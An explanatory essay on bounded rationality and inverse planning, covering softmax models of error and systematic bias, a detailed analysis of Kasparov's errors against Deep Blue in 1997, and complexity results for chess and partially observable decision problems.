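# Bounded rationality and computational limits as an explanation of human error

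## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Bounded rationality is a family of accounts in economics, psychology, philosophy and computer science that describe or judge people's choices in light of their limited time, memory and ability to calculate. Researchers in several of these fields traditionally compared people with a chooser who had no such limits, and treated any difference as a fault in the person or a sign that the person wanted something else. One argument within the family is that nobody can work out the best course of action in a large world they see only part of, so many human errors are what we should expect from an agent with finite resources who is still trying to reach its goal.

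Chess is a clear example, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has used it twice. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he notes that when two people play chess, usually one of them loses, "but not on purpose!" He explains this more fully in *If We Succeed* (2022). The loser, and possibly the winner too, made a mistake, meaning a move after which the opponent could force a win. Suppose an observer doesn't know what the players want and assumes that both are perfectly rational. A perfectly rational player makes a losing move only if they want to lose, so the observer may well conclude that the loser preferred to lose.

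Strictly speaking, this assumes that neither side can force a win from the opening position, which nearly all strong players believe, but the argument barely depends on it. The example works because everyone already knows the right answer. When the program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the sensible reading was that the world champion had wanted to win and had failed. Russell cares about the wrong answer because he wants machines to learn people's preferences by watching what they do, and a machine that mistook blunders for preferences would help people make them.

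The underlying complaint goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory. Economic man has clear and extensive knowledge of his surroundings, stable and well-organised preferences, and enough skill in computation to find the option that ranks highest on them. Simon wanted to replace him with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The phrase "bounded rationality" came two years later, as Competition Policy International noted when it reprinted the paper. Skill in computation matters most for Russell's chess player, who can see the whole board and wants one thing throughout, but still cannot work out what to do.

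### Describing a decision problem

An error is a departure from some standard, and stating that standard exactly requires a description of the problem. An example from *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, 2017), an online textbook whose readers can run and alter the agents it describes, illustrates the usual kind of description. A visitor walking in a foreign city wants a good restaurant, has no smartphone and dislikes walking. The visitor knows how good some of the restaurants are, but can judge the others only at the door, by seeing how busy they are.

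The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In this example, it is the corner where the visitor stands and the quality of each restaurant. An *action* is a step to a neighbouring corner. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens at each step. In the textbook's toy version, each step subtracts 0.01 from the total and the meal adds between 0 and 5. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. It covers more than an everyday plan because it includes the wrong turnings that the visitor hopes not to take. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected total reward. This definition causes a problem because it ignores how much thinking it takes to find the policy.

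With a map and a reliable guidebook the visitor would know the state at every moment. The problem would then be a Markov decision process, or MDP: a model of step-by-step choice in which the agent sees the current state and each action changes it, perhaps by chance. Without the guidebook it is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The agent gets only incomplete observations and must act on a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. Bayes' rule revises these probabilities. The new probability of a state s after an observation o is proportional to the old probability times the chance of seeing o if s were true:

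p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

Suppose restaurants D and E are next to each other a few blocks away. One scores 5 and the other 0, but the visitor doesn't know which, so the belief state assigns each possibility a probability of one half. One look through D's window reveals both scores, and the belief state then assigns the correct possibility a probability of one.

Restaurant A is known to be worth 3. (The textbook example has two more restaurants, omitted here.) A visitor who thinks of D only as a gamble expects 2.5 from it, the average of 5 and 0, and goes to A. A visitor who thinks one stage further realises that they will be able to look before choosing, so they can count on a meal worth 5, less a few hundredths for the walk, and they head for D and E. The two visitors have the same tastes and information, and differ only in how far ahead they thought.

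An observer who assumes that the first visitor plans perfectly will miss this and will have to explain the choice of A by the visitor's tastes. Perhaps the visitor likes A's food more than a 3 suggests, or perhaps the visitor hates walking. If D and E are ten steps further away than A, each step must carry a penalty of at least 0.2 to make A the better choice, which is twenty times the true figure. Both explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, and both are false. This is the same mistake as in Russell's chess example, though the outcome here is less dramatic than a lost game.

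The only human limit that a POMDP accounts for is ignorance. Its optimal agent forgets nothing, updates its beliefs without error and considers every possible future. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty in the 1960s, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply with the theory of rational belief, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The bettor lacks time and computing power, and no observation would help. A *resource-limited agent* has finite time, computing power and memory for its decisions, as every actual agent does.

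### From choices back to goals

In planning, an agent uses its goals and beliefs to choose actions. An observer doing *inverse planning* starts with the actions and uses a model of how the agent decides to infer the goals or beliefs that would make those actions likely. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* that people ordinarily infer one another's mental states this way, starting from the expectation that others act rationally. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the version that infers a reward function. Russell gives the example of a domestic robot that learns when its owner wants coffee by watching the owner in the morning.

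Asking people what they want is not enough, because people act on preferences that they cannot report in quantities, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out in their slides for *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Few drivers could say how much speed they trade for how much safety, though they make the trade on every journey.

In its simplest form the inference is Bayes' rule again, this time with goals in place of states:

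P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Everything the observer assumes about the agent's competence enters through the middle term, the probability of the action given the goal. If the observer takes the agent to be perfect, that term is zero for every action that falls short of the best, and a single slip rules out the true goal for good. Hardly anyone builds a model that brittle. The usual repair is *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

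P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the expected total reward of taking action a now and continuing from there, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. (The textbook writes α for β.) At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it becomes a perfect maximiser. If two actions differ in value by 1, the agent chooses the better one 50 per cent of the time at β = 0, 73 per cent at β = 1 and over 99 per cent at β = 5. Only differences in value affect these probabilities, so the same agent makes more mistakes when less is at stake, which describes some human carelessness fairly well.

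Russell's observer can calculate how likely it is that a player who throws away a game secretly wants to lose. In a simplified game, the player has two moves, one that keeps the game and one that throws it away. A good result for the player scores 1 and a bad one −1, and the observer starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the player wants to lose. Throwing the game away is exp(2β) times as likely from a player who wants to lose as from one who wants to win, where β measures how reliably the player picks the move that serves their goal. At β = 1 the factor is about 7, and after seeing the move the observer still puts the chance that the player wants to lose below 1 per cent. At β = 5 the factor is about 22,000, and the chance is 96 per cent. If the observer assumes the player is perfectly rational, the move makes them certain, however small their initial suspicion. The same move leads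 to different conclusions depending on how competent the observer assumes the player to be, and the observer can't check that assumption from a single move.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the argument fits into a few lines.

1. Many real problems are too large and too poorly observed for anyone to solve optimally.
2. People pursue goals with limited time, memory and computing power, and they use what they have tolerably well.
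3. So a poor action is often only weak evidence that the person had a different goal.
4. So a model that predicts people, or infers what they want, should represent their limits.

The claim that optimal solutions are out of reach is partly mathematical and partly empirical. Complexity theorists have proved that exact planning requires an impractical amount of computation for broad classes of problem, but researchers also have to show that the problems people face belong to those classes. Choosing a career presumably does, but choosing between two sandwiches doesn't, so the size of the problem can't explain a bad choice of sandwich.

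The argument depends most on step 2, which is a claim about people that could be false. "Tolerably well" is vague, but the argument needs it. If people's actions had no particular connection with their goals, a bad move would still be poor evidence that someone wanted to lose, but a good move would be equally poor evidence that they wanted to win, and observers could learn nothing about goals from behaviour. The argument therefore requires people to be limited enough to fail, but competent enough that their failures still roughly indicate what they were trying to do.

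In step 3, an action is "weak evidence" between two goals when it is about equally probable under both. Suppose a chess player makes a move that loses by force ten moves later, in a line deeper than the player can search. Someone who wants to win may play it because it looks good. Someone who wants to lose can't see that it loses, so has no special reason to play it either. An observer should learn next to nothing about the player's goal from this move, even though it lost the game. But a master who leaves the queen where the opponent can take it next turn was distracted or unwell, or perhaps wanted to lose, and the observer should give that last possibility more weight than before. Because of cases like this, step 3 includes the word "often". Softmax choice misses the difference between the two mistakes because it takes into account how much a mistake hurts the player's chances, but not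 how hard the mistake was to see.

To represent people's limits, Russell argues, a machine has to take account of "the actual cognitive mechanisms of humans", which is a demanding requirement. One of his reasons is that people cannot compare all the courses of action open to them, so they organise what they do into layers. A writer commits to an essay, then to the introduction, then to a sentence, and finally to each keystroke, without weighing every possible sequence of words. An observer who wants to make sense of a keystroke should know roughly where the writer is in these layers. Limits therefore shape successful action as well as errors, and a model that uses them only to explain errors will misinterpret much other behaviour.

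The last step, that a model should represent particular limits, follows only if human errors have a pattern that noise leaves out. Otherwise, one could accept that poor actions are weak evidence of odd goals and respond by lowering β, treating people as noisier and inferring less from everything they do. This is simple, and it saves Russell's observer from the worst conclusions.

### Random and systematic error

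The chapter "Cognitive biases and bounded rationality", in the textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, starts from two uses for models of sequential choice. The first is to solve practical problems, which calls for a fast algorithm that performs optimally, if the problem allows it. The second is to learn what people prefer and believe, in order to predict what they will do or to advise them. For this second use, an optimal model is useful only if it fits what people do. Evans and colleagues note that the two uses overlap, because the hard part of a practical problem is often writing down the right reward function, and the right one is usually whatever the people concerned want.

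The chapter acknowledges that the optimal model can explain a lot of behaviour, because an optimal agent can have any preferences and any initial beliefs. Plenty of behaviour that looks irrational makes sense if the person was misinformed. For example, somebody might walk past a good café to reach a closed one because they did not know that it was closed.

Some behaviour is hard to explain this way, and the chapter's main example is a smoker called Fred. Fred smokes every day, has tried several times to quit, and still wants to. He knows what smoking does to his health and, from experience, what the cravings are like, so it is hard to name a false belief that would explain his next cigarette. A craving changes what he wants, but it isn't evidence about cigarettes. Beliefs in a POMDP change in response to observations, and Fred has observed nothing new that would make him believe for a few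 minutes that smoking is worth it and then change his mind.

Fred makes the same mistake every day, so he doesn't seem to be choosing at random either. Random error is a reasonable model of throwing a ball or guessing where a distant sound came from, where the misses scatter around the target. Fred's misses are all in the same direction, which makes them a *systematic error*, one that recurs predictably. The textbook also gives more ordinary examples: students who always mean to start early and always finish just before the deadline, people who forget a string of random letters they made no effort to memorise, and people who get long division wrong though they know the method. The long division mistakes are also hard to explain with softmax because an agent that makes softmax errors becomes more accurate as the stakes rise, whereas pupils still make arithmetic mistakes in important exams.

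Systematic error provides the missing support for the conclusion in step 4. If errors recur predictably, a model that represents their source can predict them, while a model that only adds noise assigns probability to mistakes that people do not make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman also start from systematic error in their paper. The standard method infers preferences by inverting an optimal decision process, and it goes wrong when the people observed depart from optimality in a regular way.

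The textbook distinguishes between systematic errors that come from limits and those that don't. *Cognitive bounds* are limits of time, memory or computation that any finite agent has in some form. A newcomer who walks around a big city forgets where most of the restaurants were, and a few days later takes a roundabout route to one of them. A robot would do better, but for every robot there is some amount of random data that it cannot store quickly. *Cognitive biases*, as the textbook uses the term, are errors peculiar to humans that would not arise in an AI system. (Psychologists generally use the term more broadly, for any predictable human departure from a standard of good choice, whatever its cause.) The textbook's examples are time inconsistency, as with Fred and the procrastinating student, and the odd ways people weigh gains against losses in simple gambles. The descriptions of these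 gambles are so short that a lack of time or memory seems unlikely to explain the errors.

This distinction depends on whether a problem is hard for every agent once it is big enough, or trivial for a simple computer but hard for some people. The test is useful, though it sorts some cases oddly. Long division is trivial for a pocket calculator, yet people plausibly get it wrong because they lose track of a digit, which is a clear limit of memory. The chapter also cites laboratory studies in which people made systematic errors on small POMDPs that computers solve easily. Those errors cannot come from the general intractability of planning, because the problems were tractable. If limits explain them, those limits are specific to human brains and have to be measured. The chapter is suitably careful about extending laboratory results to everyday life. It describes it as plausible that people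 often meet problems too hard to solve exactly, and tasks such as planning a series of experiments as "presumably" among them.

### How much do limits explain?

The argument has a weak form, that computational limits explain some human errors, and a strong form, that they explain most of them, including many that at first look like plain irrationality.

Russell holds the weak form, at least in print. In 2022 he wrote that human irrationality arises "in part" from computational limitations, and his earlier essay calls people irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed as well as computationally limited, as if these were separate faults. The textbook also takes the weak form, since it keeps a separate heading for errors that a computer would not make. A footnote adds that the textbook presupposes no well-established scientific distinction between bounds and biases, and that many researchers trace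 biases to heuristics, which they see as shortcuts finely tuned to computational limits. This view leads towards the strong form, and Lieder and Griffiths (2020) have taken it furthest in *Resource-rational analysis*, which proposes to understand human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources.

The weak form is very hard to deny, since everyone has forgotten something like a phone number. It is enough to refute Russell's observer, who never considered that the player might have failed to see something, and to justify including limits among the explanations available to a model of people. But only the strong form gives a reason to consider limits first when an error has no obvious cause. Someone who accepts the strong form should ask what mental shortcut leads Fred to smoke and what it saves him. Someone who accepts only the weak form may decide that there is no such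 shortcut, and that Fred would still have his problem however well he could calculate.

The word "most" is also a problem, because nobody has counted human errors and the answer depends on which ones are included. The strong form looks obvious if the examples are chess blunders, forgotten passwords and bad routes across town, but not if they are smoking cigarettes and missing gym sessions. A person may well make errors of the second kind far more often than chess blunders.

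## Kasparov against Deep Blue

Limited computation explains part of Kasparov's 1997 loss to IBM's Deep Blue, but his two most famous errors in the match owe at least as much to his beliefs about the machine. A world champion's loss to a machine built to compute should be the easiest case for explaining human error by computational limits.

### The matches and the machine

Kasparov played two six-game matches against Deep Blue. He won the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2, but lost the opening game. This was the first time a reigning world champion had lost a game to a computer at normal tournament speed. The second match took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. Kasparov won game 1, lost game 2, drew the next three and lost game 6. A win counts one point and a draw half a point, so Deep Blue won by 3½–2½.

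Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), two computer scientists who followed the match in New York, report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts had expected Kasparov to score at least four points. The winner received $700,000 of a $1.1 million prize fund. The games took place on the 35th floor of a Manhattan building, while up to 500 people watched on screens on the ground floor. IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the sponsor that paid the officials. Its team had rebuilt the machine in secret since the Philadelphia match, and Kasparov had not seen any games by the new version.

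Three of the builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described the design in *Deep Blue* (2002). The 1997 machine had 30 linked processors and 480 chips designed only for chess. Such a program tries each possible move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, until it has to stop. It scores the resulting positions with a formula that adds up features such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king, and it plays the move that leads to the best score the opponent can't prevent. Deep Blue's formula used about 8,000 features. In three minutes, the normal allowance for a move, the machine typically looked about six moves ahead for each side, and much further where checks and captures left few replies. The point where the search stops is its *horizon*, and anything beyond it affects the choice only if the formula detects a sign of it. The machine also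 had an opening book, a stored list of moves that grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess) had prepared for the start of a game.

Deep Blue's speed is usually given as 200 million positions a second. It came close to that in quiet positions, but averaged 126 million over the longer searches of the match. Kasparov put his own rate at two or three a second in *Garry Kasparov: There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine* (2017). At those rates, Deep Blue would examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes and Kasparov roughly 500, yet the score was level after five games. Kasparov made up for a difference of around 50 million times by looking at the right positions.

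Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that how far ahead a grandmaster sees depends on the position and the time available. In a 1999 game he visualised the winning position fifteen moves in advance, which was unusual even for him, but later analysis showed that he had overlooked a shorter win. He considered judging a handful of moves correctly far more important in human chess than searching deeper. A player can therefore go wrong by never considering the right move or by misjudging the position at the end of a line, as well as by stopping the search too early.

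### A stray rook move

By the 44th move of game 1, Deep Blue was losing. Kasparov had two pawns within a couple of squares of the far edge of the board, where a pawn can become a queen. Deep Blue moved its rook to Kasparov's end of the board, which did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed one of them another square, and the IBM team resigned.

The rook move was reportedly caused by a bug. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) summarises the account in Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue*. Outside analysts disagreed over whether a mysterious move was weak or subtly strategic, until the programmers discovered that a bug had stopped the machine from playing the move it had calculated to be best.

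In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the forecaster Nate Silver proposed that Kasparov took the odd move for a sign of superior intelligence and lost game 2 because he respected the machine too much. If Silver is right, Kasparov made the same mistake as Russell's observer by assuming that the player was competent and inferring a reason that did not exist. Calculating further at the board would not have helped him, because the explanation for the move was in the software.

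The evidence for the theory is thin, though. Schaeffer and Plaat write that an exuberant Kasparov came down to talk to the audience after game 1, and they thought Deep Blue had played exactly as he expected. Kasparov gives his own account in *Deep Thinking* (2017), which a forum user, Leto, quotes at length in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*. Kasparov recalls wondering after game 2 how "the time-wasting computer from game one" could have played so well. He would have been less surprised if he had already believed that the machine saw unusually far. The bug may have unsettled him for an evening, but by his account the decisive shock came from game 2.

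### Resigning a drawn game

Kasparov played Black in game 2 and tried for a blocked position, which he believed the machine would not understand. The Independent's chess column called the attempt misguided. Deep Blue slowly squeezed him, and at move 36 it had a chance to win two pawns. Grandmasters in the audience expected it to take them, but it exchanged a pair of pawns and then put a bishop where it shut off Kasparov's only prospect of counterattack.

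On move 45 Deep Blue attacked Kasparov's queen with a rook, and he resigned. The Independent also judged the final position hopeless. It considered an exchange of queens, which it said would leave Black "totally helpless".

Players following the match on the internet soon found that Kasparov could instead have moved his queen deep into White's half of the board and let Deep Blue capture his bishop. After a quiet rook move, his queen would have threatened to check the white king again and again. If the king couldn't escape, the game would have been a draw by *perpetual check*, since a player can claim a draw when the same position comes up three times. Kasparov's team told him the next day, and he said it was the first time he had resigned a drawn position.

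A contributor to the forum thread *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2* remembered that several people spent all night with every computer they had before they could convince everyone that the position was a draw. The Independent reported that one computer suggested a pawn move for White that seemed to refute Black's drawing idea, and the reply that saves Black makes sense only at the end of a long variation. White can also avoid the early checks and keep the game going.

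Stronger engines have since analysed the position many times. In 2017 Milos wrote in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)* that the queen move draws despite a large initial score for White, and that all the lines reach drawn endings with seven pieces left. One participant, Tsvetkov, insisted that White wins, and his copy of Stockfish gave White a decisive advantage in one disputed ending. Another user ran three engines on it, including Stockfish, and all three evaluated it as equal. The analysis points to a long and difficult draw, so Kasparov was too hard on himself, and on Deep Blue, when he wrote of missing a "simple repetition draw".

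Limited search therefore explains part of the error. Schaeffer and Plaat place the draw slightly beyond Deep Blue's search horizon and apparently beyond Kasparov's too. Deep Blue didn't find it by searching 23 billion positions, so Kasparov was very unlikely to find it by searching 500. But failing to see a draw is not a reason to resign. Kasparov must have felt sure that he was lost, because otherwise he could have played on without risk to his score, and he had a free day before game 3.

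He got that certainty largely from his opponent. In Leto's excerpts, Kasparov says he noticed the possibility of checks and dismissed it as desperation. Computers are good at long sequences of checks, and he found it "inconceivable" that this one would let him chase its king to a draw after such a powerful game. He relied on the machine's apparent skill instead of working out the line. This is a sensible shortcut for somebody who can examine a few hundred positions, but it depended on a false belief about what the machine could calculate.

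Kasparov also wrote that he would never have given up like this against a human in the same position. The line would have been just as hard to calculate against a human, so if he is right, his beliefs about the machine made the difference. He was writing twenty years later, and people sometimes misjudge what they would have done, but his explanation doesn't flatter him. He also mentions a "fatalistic depression", the physical pain of looking at the board, and a wish to keep some dignity and save energy for the next game, all of which would have made him less willing to check the shortcut.

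His picture of how computers play led him into a second mistake. After game 3 he suggested that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue, because he could not see how one machine could find the bishop move and miss the draw. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that this did not puzzle computer-chess programmers. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, five times its usual allowance. It had been about to win material with its queen, but switched when the deeper search showed that Kasparov would get too much in return. That line of play was within Deep Blue's search horizon, while the draw was a few half-moves beyond it.

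Analysis with modern engines doesn't support the accusation either. For *Deep Blue's cheating move*, Albert Silver (2015) ran Komodo 8, Houdini 4 and Stockfish 6 on the position at move 36, and all three chose Deep Blue's pawn exchange. The queen move Kasparov had hoped for was also good for White, provided White followed it with the bishop move instead of taking pawns. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster IBM had hired to improve the machine's chess, replied to sceptical readers below the article. He wrote that IBM's seemingly suspicious behaviour was really indifference, and that the company had eventually put the machine's logs on its website. Kasparov changed his mind in *Deep Thinking*, where he noted that his laptop found the bishop move in under ten seconds and wrote that he owed the team an apology.

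### The pawn move in game 6

With the match level, Kasparov had Black again in game 6 and picked an opening he rarely used against people. On his seventh move he pushed a pawn one square to drive away a white knight. Black normally brings out a bishop first. Pushing the pawn at once lets White give up the knight for a pawn that shields the black king, which leaves the king stuck in the middle of the board with Black's own pieces in its way. Deep Blue made this sacrifice, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves and 62 minutes, as Josh Fine reported for MSNBC in *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*.

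A player could avoid this mistake without calculating. The Independent called the pawn move "a known trap", and strong players had already won with the sacrifice. Kasparov knew opening theory as well as anyone, so too little search is a poor explanation for his mistake.

Schaeffer and Plaat think it was a slip in which Kasparov mixed up the order of two moves. They cite the horror on his face when he realised his mistake. The Independent's columnist also believed he "simply forgot" the bishop move. This would be a failure of memory or attention, and strain could well have contributed, since Kasparov had looked dejected and beaten from game 4 onwards.

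Hsu, however, wrote in his book that the pawn move was part of Kasparov's preparation, as Cape Argus (2024) reports. The online article *Deep Blue versus Kasparov, 1997, Game 6* explains the reasoning. The programs that Kasparov knew could not handle the position after the sacrifice, and some had instructions never to try it because they lost so often. So he could expect Deep Blue either to sacrifice the knight and struggle, or to retreat it and lose time. But the sacrifice was in Deep Blue's opening book, so the machine played it without having to find it. Kasparov later gave much the same explanation, saying that he knew about the sacrifice and reasoned that an engine would not give up a knight without a concrete gain.

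The pawn move seems more likely to have been a deliberate gamble than a slip. Kasparov and Hsu agree that it was a gamble, though they had little reason to agree about anything. Kasparov's look of horror fits this account too, because a player whose gamble had just failed would look much the same. However, both men have reason to prefer this account, since it makes Kasparov look less careless and Hsu's win more impressive. If it was a gamble, Kasparov had a good reason to play a bad move, because he was trying to exploit a weakness that Deep Blue turned out not to have.

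The commentators made the error Russell describes during the game. One of them, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, recalled that they tried to justify Kasparov's choice of opening and told the audience that a later bad move was also part of his preparation. They were so sure of his competence that they took his distress for acting, and explained his head-shaking as a bid for "an Oscar for best drama".

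### Errors that search does explain

Limited search explains Kasparov's errors better in the drawn games. In game 5 he missed a win that began with a rook check on move 44. Albert Silver found it nearly eighteen years later, when he went through the games with an engine in the third part of *Komodo 8* (2015). All the information needed to find the win was on the board, and no false belief about Deep Blue is needed to explain why Kasparov missed it. He may also have been tired, but a rested player would probably have missed a win that hard to find too.

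Game 4 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a move was an error. In 1998 the grandmaster John Nunn, using the best software of the time, was convinced that Kasparov had missed a win by not advancing a pawn on move 51. In the second part of *Komodo 8* (2014), Albert Silver reports that the engine found a rook move that holds the draw. IBM's logs show that Deep Blue had predicted the pawn advance and had the same rook move ready. Critics had blamed Kasparov for missing a win that didn't exist because they, too, couldn't search far enough. Measuring a person against the optimal policy requires knowing that policy, and even in chess the experts can get it wrong for sixteen years.

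### How we know he was trying to win

Nobody seriously thinks Kasparov wanted to lose, and none of these explanations involves that. The games give some evidence that he wanted to win, since he won game 1 and pressed for a win in each of the three draws, but most of it comes from his record and what he stood to lose. Kasparov had been world champion since 1985, when he was 22. He arrived in New York with the highest rating of his career and had just beaten most of his closest rivals at a tournament in Linares. By losing, he received $300,000 less than he would have for winning, and he lost a good deal of prestige.

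Kasparov's behaviour after the match is even stronger evidence that he did not throw it, because a player who had lost on purpose would have had good reason to keep quiet. At the final press conference he said he was embarrassed and ashamed, and he again hinted that IBM had cheated. He had asked for printouts of the machine's calculations and complained that he had not received them all. He then used an article in Time magazine to challenge IBM to ten more games, with an independent organiser and all the money going to the winner.

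The suspicion that Kasparov lost on purpose isn't absurd in itself, and he had anticipated a similar one before. In Hamburg in 1985 he played 32 chess computers at once, eight of them models sold under his own name. When he got into trouble against one of these eight, he realised that people would accuse him of losing on purpose to get publicity for the manufacturer, as he recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer*. He tried harder and won all 32 games. In 1997 there was also a possible motive, since IBM valued its free publicity at $500 million. An observer who saw only the 19 moves of game 6 would not know about the motive or the protests, and would have much less reason to rule out a deliberate loss.

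### What the example leaves out

Kasparov called chess a "100 percent information game". Both players see the whole position, whereas poker players have to guess at hidden cards. In 2017 he wrote that chess also has "strict rules and a clear goal", and contrasted it with business, education and investing. Chess is therefore a good example of how the size of a problem alone affects a decision-maker. But it doesn't illustrate the visitor's uncertainty about which restaurant was good, or Fred's conflict over whether to smoke.

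The match was less transparent than the game itself, because Kasparov couldn't see how his opponent worked. If the match is modeled as a POMDP, Deep Blue's program was the hidden part of the state, and Kasparov assigned most of his probability to the wrong kind of program. He thought that seeing even one earlier game in the machine's new style would have completely changed how he played and reacted. In Leto's excerpts, he called IBM's decision to hide those games the strongest move of the match. His errors in games 2 and 6 both depended on misjudging what the machine could do, so seeing some of Deep Blue's earlier games might have helped him more than thinking faster.

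Russell's point still holds, because a false belief can also make someone who wants to win play a losing move. But an observer who attributed both of Kasparov's losses to limited calculation would expect him to make the same errors against any opponent, and Kasparov said he would not have resigned game 2 against a human.

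## Why optimal policies are out of reach

A perfect way to play chess exists, although neither Kasparov nor Deep Blue played perfectly in 1997. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the essential argument in 1913. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and modern rules end a game that goes on too long without a capture or a pawn move. So either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Nobody has proved which of the three is true.

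*Practice makes perfect*, in Plus Magazine, explains that perfect play is possible in theory. The easiest proof uses *backward induction*, which starts by labelling every final position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Each position one move from the end then gets the best label that the player to move can reach. Repeating this step eventually labels the opening position and finds a best move in every position, which gives an optimal policy. The drawback is the number of positions to label.

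Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that about 10^120 games of chess are possible. He assumed a thousand possibilities for each pair of a white move and a black reply, and forty pairs in a game. Backward induction takes less work than going through every game, because many games share positions and each position needs to be labeled only once. The computer scientist John Tromp estimated from random samples that chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. At its average speed in the match, Deep Blue would need about 10^29 years to examine them all. A million machines, each a million times as fast, would still need millions of times the age of the universe.

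Large numbers like these don't prove that a game is hard. Aviezri Fraenkel, a mathematician at the Weizmann Institute, uses the example of nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A hundred heaps of up to a hundred counters allow more than 10^200 positions, but a patient child could play perfectly with pencil and paper. The child writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and whenever possible makes a move that leaves an even number of ones in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move takes two counters from the heap of 3 and leaves 001, 100 and 101. Chess may also have an easy strategy that nobody has found.

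### Chess on a bigger board

Complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, gives the best reason to doubt that. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the input makes an n³ algorithm take eight times as long, while a 2^n algorithm takes twice as long each time the input grows by one. P is the class of problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm, and theorists usually treat everything outside P as intractable. The convention is rough, since n^100 steps are impractical and 2^n steps are manageable when n is 10.

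An ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, so Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an n by n board, with one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board gets larger. In 1981 they proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for generalised chess would therefore give one for every problem in EXPTIME, and theorists have known since the 1960s that some of those problems have none. So no polynomial-time algorithm for generalised chess exists, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

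Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's unconditional theorem applies to a game that can last far longer than tournament chess. They left out the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the length of a game can grow exponentially with the size of the board. If the rule is included with a move limit that grows only polynomially with the board, the problem falls into PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nearly all theorists believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

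### Planning with incomplete information

Suppose a doctor is looking after a patient with a fever. Every morning the doctor either treats the patient or waits, and every evening the patient's temperature is up or down, which is an unreliable sign of whether the infection has gone. The doctor has one decision to make on the first morning. On the second morning a policy must cover two situations, one after a rise and one after a fall, and on the third morning four. With O possible observations and T steps, a policy has to cover

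1 + O + O² + … + O^(T−1) = (O^T − 1)/(O − 1)

situations. If A actions are available in each, the number of policies is

A^((O^T − 1)/(O − 1)).

Over ten days, the doctor's policy covers 1,023 situations, and there are 2^1023 possible policies, or about 9 × 10^307. This count leaves out policies that sometimes choose at random, but they cannot improve the best expected result here.

As with nim, the large number of possible policies doesn't by itself show that the best one is hard to find. A fully observed problem with a hundred states, two actions and ten steps has 2^1000 policies, but backward induction finds the best one with about 200,000 multiplications. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, confirmed that an optimal policy for an MDP can be computed in polynomial time, whether the number of steps is finite or infinite.

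Even the doctor's ten-day problem is easy for a computer. A program can list every sequence of actions and observations, about 350,000 decision points in all, compute the belief state at each one with Bayes' rule, and apply backward induction. But each extra day multiplies the work by four. At a billion decision points a second, a thirty-day problem would take about 12 years and a forty-day problem about 13 million years. Shortcuts exist for an example this small, since many histories lead to nearly the same belief, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis gave strong reason to think that no shortcut works for every POMDP.

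They proved that deciding whether any policy for a POMDP achieves a given expected total reward is PSPACE-complete. Their theorem applies when the input lists all of the POMDP's states, actions, probabilities and rewards, and the number of steps is no larger than the number of states.

The proof turns a logical puzzle into a POMDP. The puzzle is to determine whether there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z, and so on, that satisfies a long list of conditions. In the POMDP, the agent chooses x and z, while y is set at random. One condition is also picked at random at the start and checked at the end. Because the agent can't see which condition was picked, a policy that is certain to succeed has to satisfy all of them, so finding such a policy solves the puzzle.

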